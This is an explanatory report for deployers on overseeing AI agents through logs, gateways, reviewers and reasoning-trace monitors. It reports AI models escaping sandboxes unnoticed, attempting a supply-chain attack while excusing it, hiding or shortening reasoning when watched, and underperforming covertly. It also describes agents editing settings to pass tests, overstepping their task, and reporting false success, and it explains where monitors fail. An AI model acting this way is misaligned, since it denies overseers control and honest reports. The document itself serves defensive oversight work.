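AISI tested more recent models in a setting where monitoring their actions alone ought to have been enough. It told the models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach and do. The monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. The details come from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results that AISI published on 2 December. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 actually carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

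The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused. If those are included, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (45% of the remaining 36%). AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers would not be running. But the 45% is a share of all attempts, including any that failed, so the monitor must have missed at least 45% of the successful escapes, and perhaps a much larger share.

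The comparison with earlier models also mixes the ability to escape with the ability to evade the monitor. A model can score low because the monitor caught it or because it never found a way to escape. Some of the rise from under 15% to 45% may come from newer models being better at escaping.

In the same report, the monitor caught nearly all the exits that needed the most complicated actions. An agent that has to take more steps to cause harm gives the monitor more to detect. If the shop makes reaching the customer database take six unusual steps instead of one, an action-only monitor has six chances to catch the agent. Strong isolation and action monitoring reinforce each other, and the AISI figure for the weakest sandbox shows that the monitor may be of little use on its own.

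OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, gave more favourable results. The company compared monitors that saw only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum that quotes OpenAI's system card (the safety document published with a model), reports that action-only monitors worked better on Astra than on its predecessors and were very hard for the model to evade in a sandbox-escape test. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the laboratories used different models, sandboxes and monitors, and AISI was unable to complete its own agent tests of Astra before the release. A deployer can't assume that either number applies to its own agent.

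### What a trace can leave out

Reasoning traces, even when available, are often not faithful, meaning that they don't contain the considerations that produced the answer. A model can use a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, or give a respectable reason for something it would have done anyway. A trace can still be useful without being perfectly faithful, since a monitor needs only enough of a clue to raise an alarm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers invest in reading traces while accepting that this, like every other known method of oversight, lets some misbehaviour through.

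A real incident shows what an unhelpful trace looks like. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other providers' models gave similar results.

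A monitor reading such a trace finds a stated reason why the attack is harmless. It is hard to tell whether the model in any sense believed that reason, and it hardly matters to the overseer. The attack is plain in the tool calls, and the reasoning excuses it. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

Models can also reason without writing a trace. AISI measures this by finding the hardest mathematics problems a model can solve without written working and estimating how long a strong competition student would need for them. The estimate was about 40 minutes for Astra, according to 凤凰网, and about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before it. When AISI first assessed Astra, it cautioned that some of the problems might have been in the model's training data, which would inflate the estimate. If even part of the increase is real, Astra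 can do a good deal of planning internally that earlier models had to write down, and only someone with access to its activations could look for it.

OpenAI tests how far a model can control what it writes in its reasoning trace by giving it instructions about the trace, such as leaving something out, and counting how often it complies. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that reasoning models were bad at this. Six months later, there was much less reason for reassurance. On traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. AISI also found recent models better at leaving out what they were told to leave out, although they still had trouble doing so consistently in traces tens of thousands of words long. These tests measure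 compliance with explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out unasked.

Agents may behave differently when they think they are being watched. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told about a monitor, and *Astra is hard to monitor* adds that Astra shortened its reasoning most when it was doing something wrong. A deployer that announces its reasoning monitor in the agent's standing prompt may therefore get less reasoning to read.

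The trace is still useful. OpenAI gave Astra mathematical side tasks that it could solve only with written working, and a monitor that saw everything and was looking for stray mathematics detected every one. OpenAI concludes that the model probably can't hide complex reasoning inside innocent text, and that the danger is largely confined to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. The LessWrong commentary disputes the second conclusion. It argues that a model could do the harmless parts of a harmful task in writing and the incriminating part without writing it down, just as a conspirator whose notebook the police read can still use it for train times while keeping the plot out of it.

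### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Astra set off a public argument about how far OpenAI was responsible for the model's reduced monitorability. OpenAI's own system card reports "a substantial decrease" in how much the reasoning traces reveal. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that Astra did significantly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even when the monitor saw both actions and reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that the model seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that the two sides had co-written Korbak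 et al. (2025), which asked developers to test their models' monitorability and publish the results.

Much of the argument concerned recurrent depth, a design in which a model passes its internal state through some of its layers more than once before it writes the next token. This lets the model do more computation per token. OpenAI confirmed using a small amount of recurrent depth but attributes the loss of monitorability to a jump in intelligence. It denies that the architecture was responsible, and also denies having trained the model directly on how its traces looked.

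*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this on several grounds. The drop is larger than the earlier trend would predict, and no one seems to have forecast it. OpenAI reported in March that reinforcement learning reduces a model's control over its trace, but Astra's control increased as training went on. The losses were also concentrated in tests where a model would have something to hide. This last point is weaker than it looks, because a capable model may be able to complete some of those tests without much written reasoning.

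Outsiders are badly placed to settle this because OpenAI doesn't offer customers the mode in which Astra answers without reasoning, so they can't repeat the most worrying measurement. OpenAI also maintains that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, citing safer responses to difficult requests drawn from real use. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes a seesaw in which models may be getting safer while they get harder to monitor. The two trends aren't independent, because part of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's good conduct comes from reading its traces, and that evidence is weaker if the traces reveal less.

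### Why traces may go on getting less informative

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) tracked how well a model reasons without writing and how well it controls what it writes in its reasoning trace, as proxies for monitorability. Models reason better without writing when pretraining has made them better at predicting text, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the trace. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

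The study partly supports both sides of the Astra dispute. Better prediction is close to what any developer means by progress, which supports OpenAI's view that intelligence alone causes some of the damage. But the study also found that architecture and training data matter, and developers choose those. Only OpenAI can investigate how much each factor contributed to Astra.

Grading the traces during training creates another risk. A model that earns more reward when its reasoning looks good may learn to make it look good, whatever the model is doing. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some models, investigated, and judged a substantial effect unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found OpenAI's case fairly persuasive and estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the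 accident would otherwise have caused. A deployer cannot detect such an accident and learns of it only if the provider discloses it.

The expectation that models will become harder to monitor is now fairly widely shared. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), an AISI report published in May and based on 25 interviews with experts in AI companies, government, campaign and research groups and universities, described how the foundations of oversight were likely to erode without intervention. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in the models it tested before release. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, so the trend isn't confined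 to one company.

The missing traces may be less useful to a deployer than results from GPT-5 suggest, because that model wrote down most of its plans. A team that negotiates for access to traces because of those results may get them just as they are becoming less revealing.

### When a monitor does better with less

More evidence often improves a monitor's performance, but it can also hurt it in at least two ways.

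A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning also reads its account of why a step is fine, and may be persuaded by it. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. In the Mythos 5 incident, the agent's reasoning could have misled a monitor in this way. A monitor that saw only an agent planting malicious code in a stranger's project would have had no reason to hesitate to flag it, but one that also read the argument about simulated targets might have.

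The other is the volume of text. In METR's experiment, the weaker monitors were more likely to overlook a side job when the main job, and therefore its record, was long. One missed an agent stopping midway through a machine-learning exercise to solve an unrelated puzzle. Adding thousands of words of reasoning to such a record gives a weak monitor more text in which to lose track of what the agent is doing.

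A deployer that does get summaries can guard against persuasion by running two monitors, one of which never sees the reasoning, and having a person review the runs where they disagree. If each monitor wrongly flags 5% of the shop's 980 harmless runs, the pair could raise up to 98 false alarms, compared with 49 for one monitor. The extra alerts are probably worth reviewing for a coding agent that can change login settings on a live shop, but may not be for one that handles minor bug fixes.

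### What a deployer loses without the trace

A deployer with clear rules and good logs can detect leaks and permission breaches almost as well without the agent's reasoning trace. It does lose the explanation for them, which matters because an instruction planted by an attacker calls for a different response from a shortcut the agent took on its own. A deployer without clear rules loses much more, because it was relying on the trace to identify which actions were out of bounds.

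Losing access to the reasoning trace matters even less for catching honest mistakes and false reports. Tests, reviewers and file histories reveal both, and an agent that doesn't know it is wrong won't say so in its reasoning. The trace mostly saves time in working out how a mistake arose or whether the agent knew its report was false.

Losing access to the reasoning makes cheating substantially harder to catch. In METR's tests, the share of runs that got past the monitor rose from 20% to 48% without the reasoning. This is the nearest available measure, although those agents were hiding side tasks rather than faking test results. The loss should be smaller where cheating leaves an obvious mark in the files, and larger where the shortcut could pass for a repair, as the settings edit could. It should also be smaller for models that write down less of their reasoning, but only because the provider's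 monitoring would be worse, not because the deployer's would improve.

In principle, withheld reasoning hurts the deployer most when the failure is concealed underperformance, because a decision to hold back may appear nowhere else. Yet the provider may be hardly better at catching it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and hide this from a monitor reading its reasoning, the model succeeded. The company concluded that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Both provider and deployer can still give the agent some tasks of known difficulty and look for failures on work it has previously done without trouble.

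## Monitoring an agent's actions

A deployer can build a working monitor from records it makes itself, even if the model's API returns only answers and tool calls. It can log what its agent requests, what the tools do and what changes on its own machines. It has to keep those records where the agent can't access them, because an agent that edits a settings file to pass a test could also edit a log. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends designing controls with the expectation that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. This US guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but its practices may also apply to deployers.

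### An identity for each agent

If the coding agent runs under the account of the developer who started it, the file history records that the developer raised the login limit, and nobody can tell the agent's edits from the developer's own. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns against this, and against shared passwords and long-lived API keys, because they make it hard to establish who did what. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

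Chan and colleagues define agent identifiers as markers that indicate whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. At the shop, a useful identifier would name the agent, its version, the run and the developer who requested it. Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. If every tool call carries the identifier, the security team can search these logs for a single run.

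Monitoring is harder when agents start other agents. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was no method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. A deployer can partly address this by issuing credentials only through a central service, so that a sub-agent without its own identifier can't use tools unless it uses its parent's credentials. That possibility is one reason to prefer short-lived credentials that work only for their rightful holder.

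A team can also set permissions for an agent that has its own identity. If the agent's account can write to the login code but not to the settings file, any edit it tries to make to the settings file fails. An instruction in a rules file gives much weaker protection than a permission, which works whether or not the model obeys its prompt. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, describes such a file as a prompt that the team writes once and every agent reads.

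Permissions can't stop an agent from doing harm with the access it has. To fix the date comparison, the agent needs write access to the login code, and with that access it could delete the check for failed logins. The service that issues identities and permissions should run on a separate machine, and the agent's account should have no right to change its own permissions.

Standards in this area are unfinished. In February, NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and it now takes comments on a rolling basis.

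### A gateway for tool calls

A gateway is a program that sits between the agent and its tools. It receives each request, checks it against the agent's permissions, carries it out with credentials that the agent never holds, and records the request and the result. If the tools accept calls only from the gateway, the agent can't use them by going around it. The gateway should run on a different machine from the agent and write to storage that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a similar arrangement for network access, with a strict list of allowed destinations and a monitored gateway for any traffic the agent needs.

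This setup catches calls to forbidden tools, uploads to unlisted destinations and suspicious values, such as a login limit of 500. It misses what happens inside a permitted tool, such as a test script changing the settings file.

A standard logging library may record even less. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the records software produces. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that a record of a tool call should include the tool's name, but the arguments and result are included only if someone turns them on. Libraries should also leave out prompts and model outputs by default. With these defaults, the log would show the settings edit as a successful call to a file-editing tool, without the file name or value.

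The defaults are reasonable because this content takes up space and may include personal data. For production systems, the conventions recommend storing the content separately, under its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the main record. The shop should probably do this because its login tests contain passwords.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add fields for the agent's identifier, version and conversation, which help an overseer reassemble a run. The provider-name field contains only the library's best guess, so it isn't evidence of which company served the model.

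### Operating-system and network logs

Operating system logs can record script actions that are missing from the gateway's record, so the shop could detect the settings edit whichever way the agent made it. The logging software should run outside the container or virtual machine in which the agent works. The agent should not have administrator rights, because an administrator can usually switch logging off. The software should also send each entry to another machine immediately, before anything on the first machine can alter it.

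These logs record what the agent did but not why. A network log usually has the destination and size of an encrypted upload but not its contents, so a large upload to a code-hosting site could be an ordinary code push or a copy of the customer database. Changes inside another company's service leave even less evidence on the shop's machines. If the agent deletes records from a hosted database, the shop needs that service's audit log, which is of little use unless the agent has its own account there.

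Logs must also be kept long enough. In slides on preparing for AI incidents, AWS (2026) advises customers to check that they keep records for longer than they typically take to detect a problem. If the shop deleted its logs after 30 days but took six weeks to discover the changed login limit, the record of that change would be gone.

### Comparing the report with what changed

When the run ends, a program outside the agent's environment can list every file that differs from the starting copy and compare this list with the agent's report. The shop's agent reported correcting a date comparison, but the list also contains the settings file, so the program raises an alarm. This check takes little compute and doesn't need an AI model.

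The program should also rerun the tests itself with the original settings file. At the shop, the tests would fail because the test account would lock again, and the team would learn what the edit was for.

Some of the tests should be hidden from the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites Mehta's analysis of 1,750 coding-agent runs, in which one model always submitted an answer but solved only 44% of the tasks according to an external check. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports 11 runs in which OpenAI's Codex agent said it had finished and that its own tests passed, but its work failed more than half of the hidden tests. The paper avoids calling these reports lies, since the agent may have accurately described tests that checked too little.

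Comparing the start and end states misses anything the agent changes and then reverts. For example, an agent could raise a limit, run the tests and restore the old value, and only the operating-system log would show the two edits.

### An AI model that reviews the record

The checks so far depend on rules written in advance. An AI reviewer can also judge actions those rules don't cover. Anthropic built one into its coding agent, Claude Code, as a feature called auto mode. It needs nothing that a provider withholds. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and tool results because attackers often plant instructions there.

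When Anthropic restored the commentary and results, the reviewer missed more actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. A deployer's reviewer therefore needs the original ticket as well as the log.

Auto mode reviews an action in up to two stages. A quick yes-or-no check errs towards blocking, and a slower check with written reasoning re-examines whatever the quick one flags. The quick check alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, compared with 0.4% for the two together. However, adding the second check raised the share of 52 real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined,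 the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had permitted the action. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the history of a shared code repository.

File edits inside the project folder skip the reviewer, because developers can inspect them later through version control. If the shop's settings file is in that folder, auto mode would not have checked the edit.

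BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 overreaching actions, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. The separate figures for actions that reached the reviewer imply that 51 of the 115 misses never did, which suggests how much this exemption matters. The reviewer also missed 70% of the overreaching actions that did reach it. These rates would be far too pessimistic for ordinary work, but the experiment was designed to create borderline cases like the settings edit.

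The reviewer should run under a separate account, with instructions that the agent can't edit, and should read the gateway's record instead of the scaffold's. Inside a sub-agent, the parent's instruction appears where the user's message would normally be, so everything looks authorised to the reviewer. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when the parent hands over the work.

### A person who can stop the run

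Many deployers rely on a person to approve each risky action, but people do this badly when they have to do it often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. In a study for the company, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and in each session one request was secretly replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

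The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic also published the study to justify making auto mode the default. But the decline over a session fits NIST's warning that frequent requests lead people to click "allow" by reflex.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The shop could have a developer approve the agent's plan and its few most important actions, and leave routine actions to automatic checks.

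Whoever is in charge also needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on its cooperation. The control should revoke the agent's credentials at the gateway, cut its network access and freeze its machine without wiping it, so the evidence survives. AWS warns that killing an agent can corrupt the state of other systems that depend on its work, so the team should decide in advance where each agent can safely stop, and practise stopping it there.

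### What third-party tools receive

Security vendors sell products for most of these layers. Asking what data a product receives is a quick way to test the vendor's claims.

| Type of tool | Data it receives | What it would have of the settings edit | Claim its data can't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gateway | Calls and results that the deployer routes through it | The file and value, or only the name of a script | That it covers every action |
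| Guardrail classifier | Whatever text the deployer submits, such as a prompt or a proposed call | The proposed edit, if the deployer submits tool calls | That it knows what an action actually did |
| Tracing platform | Records from a library inside the scaffold | Perhaps only the tool's name | That it keeps a complete audit trail by default |
| Endpoint security | Processes, file writes and connections on machines where it is installed | The file write and the process behind it | That it knows whether the edit served the task |

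If a vendor offers to monitor a closed model's reasoning, the product must be reading a summary or the agent's visible commentary.

A guardrail classifier's accuracy depends heavily on its training data. *Parallax* (2026) tested a security system on 50 legitimate agent actions. At its strictest setting, the system blocked 18 of them, 14 because a classifier labelled them as attacks with a confidence of 1.00. The classifier was trained on the text of prompt injections (instructions that attackers plant in what a model reads), and it wrongly flagged ordinary actions such as writing files and sending emails. A vendor's score for detecting malicious text is therefore a poor guide to how its product will perform on tool calls.

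Classifiers that work from a deployer's own rules look more promising. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026), Perplexity's Decider v1.2 caught 86.4% of violations with 1.12% false alarms when given only definitions of the rules. When given examples as well, it caught 98.5% with 0.37% false alarms, and most of the other commercial models improved similarly. The shop can expect to gain more from writing a few examples of forbidden edits than from switching vendors.

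A low false alarm rate doesn't by itself show that a scanner is effective. *SkillGate* (2026) compared scanners that look for malicious "skill files", which give coding agents extra instructions. Of 1,500 harmless files, two existing scanners wrongly flagged 50.4% and 17.4%, while the paper's own tool flagged 1.13%. Another scanner flagged only 0.73%, but that was because it rarely flagged any file, malicious or not.

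Buyers should also ask how the agent performs with the tool switched off. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with no safeguards, so the result reflects the models' own resistance much more than the effect of auto mode. OpenAI's equivalent feature cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

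Tracing platforms don't all use the same field names. Wang (2026) noted in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the conventions still had no official release in August. Axiom, a tracing company, calls the arguments of a tool call `gen_ai.tool.arguments` in its documentation, while OpenTelemetry's page uses `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`. A search for the wrong name would find no arguments even if the platform had stored them all. The shop can check by having its agent make a harmless edit and then looking for the new value in each product.

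### An invented example of a day's alarms

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, one of which is harmful. Its action-only monitor catches 80% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day, the monitor raises 0.8 real alarms and about 100 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 0.8 ÷ 100.8, or about 0.8%.

Now suppose reading the agents' reasoning would let the monitor catch 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flag only 0.1% of harmless ones. All the figures here are invented, including the 15 minutes a reviewer needs for each alarm.

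| | Actions only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms per day | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| False alarms per day | 100 | 10 |
| Precision | 0.8% | 8.7% |
| Alarms for each real one | 126 | 11.5 |
| Reviewing time per day | 25 hours | 2.7 hours |

If the monitor sees only the agent's actions, the company needs more than three people reviewing alarms for eight hours every day, which takes four to five employees once weekends are covered. One person could do each day's review in a morning if the monitor also saw the agent's reasoning.

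Most of the improvement comes from the drop in false alarms. If the monitor caught 95% of harmful runs but still wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, precision would rise only to 0.9%. If it still caught 80% but wrongly flagged just 0.1%, precision would be 7.4%. A company that can't get the reasoning can therefore recover much of the benefit by tightening permissions, which removes many ambiguous cases, and by using a second automatic check to filter the alarms. If that check removed nine in ten false alarms but also discarded one in eight real ones, precision would still reach about 6.5%.

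Reviewers make mistakes too, especially when more than 99% of the alarms they read are false. If the monitor flags 80% of harmful runs and reviewers recognise only half of those, the company catches 40%. It can measure how many real alarms reviewers recognise by slipping staged harmful runs into the queue and counting how many they catch.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

Automatically blocking an agent's actions can prevent harm, but every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. Reviewing actions afterward avoids these interruptions, but it may detect harm only after it has occurred.

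The false alarm rate for single actions can understate how much blocking disrupts a run. Auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of tool calls. If a run includes 100 such calls and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%. If every block ended the run, about a third of these runs would fail unnecessarily. Auto mode instead tells the agent why it blocked the call and lets it try a safer approach. This could also help a determined agent look for a way around the block, so after three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode stops and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

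The choice between blocking and later review should depend mainly on whether someone can undo the action before it does harm. Sending customer data to an outside address, deleting a live database or switching off a log should trigger an immediate block, even if that causes some false alarms. Edits to a separate copy of the code can usually wait for review.

The settings edit falls between these cases, because the new login limit doesn't take effect until the live shop restarts. The shop could let the agent make the edit but automatically hold any release that changes a security setting until a person approves it. The agent could then finish its work at three in the morning, and the login limit on the live site would still be 5 when the developer arrived.

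## Testing how much a reasoning summary tells

If the shop's API returns reasoning summaries, the security team can add them to its action monitor. How much the summaries help depends on which parts of the reasoning the summariser kept.

Suppose that before editing the settings, the agent reasoned roughly like this: "The lockout is breaking the tests. The ticket doesn't cover login settings, so changing them is probably not allowed. This may only be a test environment anyway. Try 500." The shop might receive the summary "Adjusting the login configuration so the test suite can finish." That summary contains nothing false, but it omits the agent's doubt about whether the environment was real and its brief thought that the change probably wasn't allowed, which was the best evidence that the edit wasn't an honest mistake.

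A summary can also change the order of events. If the agent picked 500 first and looked for a justification afterwards, the summary may present the number as the result of a diagnosis. A summary can also omit the exact words a monitor relies on. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues quote the reasoning of a model that had been given a motive to fail a question: "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." A summary reporting that the model weighed the options and chose C would give a monitor nothing to flag.

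### Why a good summariser drops these things

A summariser can follow its instructions and still omit what a monitor needs. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) includes a prompt for reducing each segment of reasoning to its "most important conclusion or core logical outcome". A summary written this way could leave out a rule that the agent considered and then ignored, because the rule is neither a conclusion nor an outcome. No provider is known to use this prompt, but any summariser that aims for readability has to be selective and will tend to keep what bears on the answer. Providers also have a reason to leave out detail because they fear distillation. Anthropic presents summarising as a way to prevent misuse and aims to keep the key ideas, which may not include an agent's passing doubt about permission.

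Summaries are still worth having because they can reveal things that final answers often omit. For example, a summary that mentions switching from the login code to the configuration reveals a change of plan that the shop's agent left out of its final report. In tests of open-weight models, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that a monitor reading only the answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the influence of a misleading hint.

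A shorter text can also be easier to search. *How does information access affect LLM monitors*, a post on LessWrong, describes a monitor that caught 61.7% of subtle side tasks when Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran without its reasoning mode and 20.0% when it ran with it. The post attributes the gap partly to length, since the transcripts without reasoning were about ten times shorter. Those transcripts were not summaries, however, and when the evidence was filtered well, the model was easier to monitor with reasoning than without. A summariser that filtered well for monitoring might therefore be more useful than the raw trace, but providers build their summarisers for other purposes.

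### How little anyone has measured

No published experiment seems to have compared one monitor's performance on the same agent runs with the full traces and with the provider's own summaries. Providers have both texts and could easily do this, but outsiders usually can't. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a post in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum from the time of OpenAI's o3 model, complained that no tools existed to assess how faithful the summaries were. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that third parties still can't reproduce a developer's monitorability scores without the traces.

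The nearest thing to a direct comparison is METR's experiment with hidden side jobs. The last column below follows from METR's averages.

| Agent | What the monitors read | Caught without it | Caught with it | Net share of misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Full trace | 52% | 80% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Summary | 72% | 78% | 21% |

Sonnet's higher starting rate doesn't fully account for its smaller gain, because the summaries also helped monitors catch a smaller share of the runs they had missed. But the two agents behaved differently, METR warns that their data are not directly comparable, and the Sonnet runs that monitors had missed may have been the hardest to catch. Sonnet's full traces might not have helped much either.

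In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) compared hidden reasoning, which they recovered while documenting a security flaw, with the summaries that the APIs returned. The comparison covered 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol, all on competition mathematics problems. On a separate set of programming problems, the summaries were about a fifth as long as the reasoning.

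In nine of the 18 traces, the model gave the answer before working it out. Although this could reflect badly on the model, eight of the nine Opus summaries also put the answer first and did not disguise the calculation that followed. The ninth changed "Let me verify by computing" to "Let me set up coordinates", so a reader would mistake a check on a remembered answer for the way the model found it. In another case, the model half-remembered a value, marked it with a question mark and then calculated a different one, but the summary reported the abandoned value as a fact. One GPT-5.6 Sol summary covered only the end of the reasoning, about how to present the answer, and contained no mathematics.

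These examples show that the losses happen, but not how often they would cause a monitor to miss a bad run, because the problems gave the models no occasion to break a rule. Panfilov and colleagues also had no original traces to check the recovered texts against, although they kept only texts whose length was within 5% of the token count the API reported.

Research on models trained to reason briefly gives some idea of how summarising might affect monitoring, though the parallel is loose because these models wrote less reasoning themselves and no second model condensed it. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a planted cue had changed the answer. For one version of a small Qwen model trained to reason much more briefly, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue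 in 40% of responses, compared with 6% for the original. Sometimes the shorter reasoning still mentioned the cue but presented it as confirming a conclusion reached on other grounds. But signs of flattery remained even in the shortest reasoning, so some faults may survive summarising much better than others.

Apollo Research calls reading a model's reasoning a primary method for detecting that the model suspects a test. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had the full reasoning of three Claude models but not of GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases with reasoning switched on and 26.5% with it off. For a preview of Opus 4.5, the figures were 17.1% and 12.7%. Some of the extra mentions probably appeared in the reasoning itself, but reasoning might also make a model more suspicious. The results therefore don't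 isolate the effect of having the full reasoning, and they don't show how many of these mentions a summary would have kept.

### A test the shop can run

An open-weight model gives the shop full traces that it can summarise for itself. The test has four steps.

1. **Collect runs with known faults.** Guan and colleagues use coding tasks that no one can complete honestly, so if the tests pass, the agent must have subverted them. At the shop, the tests could require a higher login limit while the ticket forbids changing it. Runs in which the agent gives up and reports the problem belong with the clean ones, or the monitor could score well just by recognising the task. Davies and Bearman recommend including a scenario with biased reasoning, such as an agent that talks itself into a fault. A summary that keeps the excuse and drops the hesitation could mislead a monitor more than the trace does.
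2. **Have another model summarise the traces.** It should summarise each block of reasoning separately, as a provider does, without knowing which runs are faulty. The shop can work out how short to make the summaries by comparing its provider's reasoning token counts with the summaries it receives. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports a median of about 592 tokens for GPT-5.4 mini's non-empty summaries and a median compression of about 4.2 times. A suitable prompt, applied to traces from DeepSeek's R1, produced summaries of similar length and style.
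3. **Run the same monitor on three versions of each run.** All three include the tool calls, results and final report. One adds the trace, one adds the summary and one adds nothing. The monitor gives each version a suspicion score and quotes its evidence word for word, as one of the prompts in *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) requires.
4. **Set a separate threshold for each version,** so that each flags 5% of the clean runs. Extra text can raise or lower all of a monitor's scores, and with a single threshold the shop might mistake a more trigger-happy monitor for a better-informed one.

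### Invented results for 200 runs

If the shop collects 80 faulty runs and 120 clean ones, each threshold allows six false alarms. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for each catch rate, treating the threshold as fixed.

| Version | Faulty runs caught, of 80 | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With full trace | 64 | 80% | 70–87% |
| With summary | 48 | 60% | 49–70% |
| No reasoning | 40 | 50% | 39–61% |

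The trace adds 24 catches and the summary adds eight, so the summary provides a third of the benefit. Since the monitor judged the same runs each time, the shop should compare the results run by run. Suppose the monitor caught 20 faulty runs with the trace that it missed with the summary, and four with the summary that it missed with the trace. The difference is 16 runs out of 80, or 20 percentage points. Its standard error is √(20 + 4 − 16²/80) ÷ 80, or about 5.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 31 points. The interval excludes zero, so the monitor clearly did worse with the summary than with the trace in this test.

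The summary's advantage over no summary is less certain. If the monitor caught 15 runs only with the summary and 7 only without it, the gain is 10 percentage points, with an interval from about −1 to 21. The shop would need more runs before concluding that summaries help.

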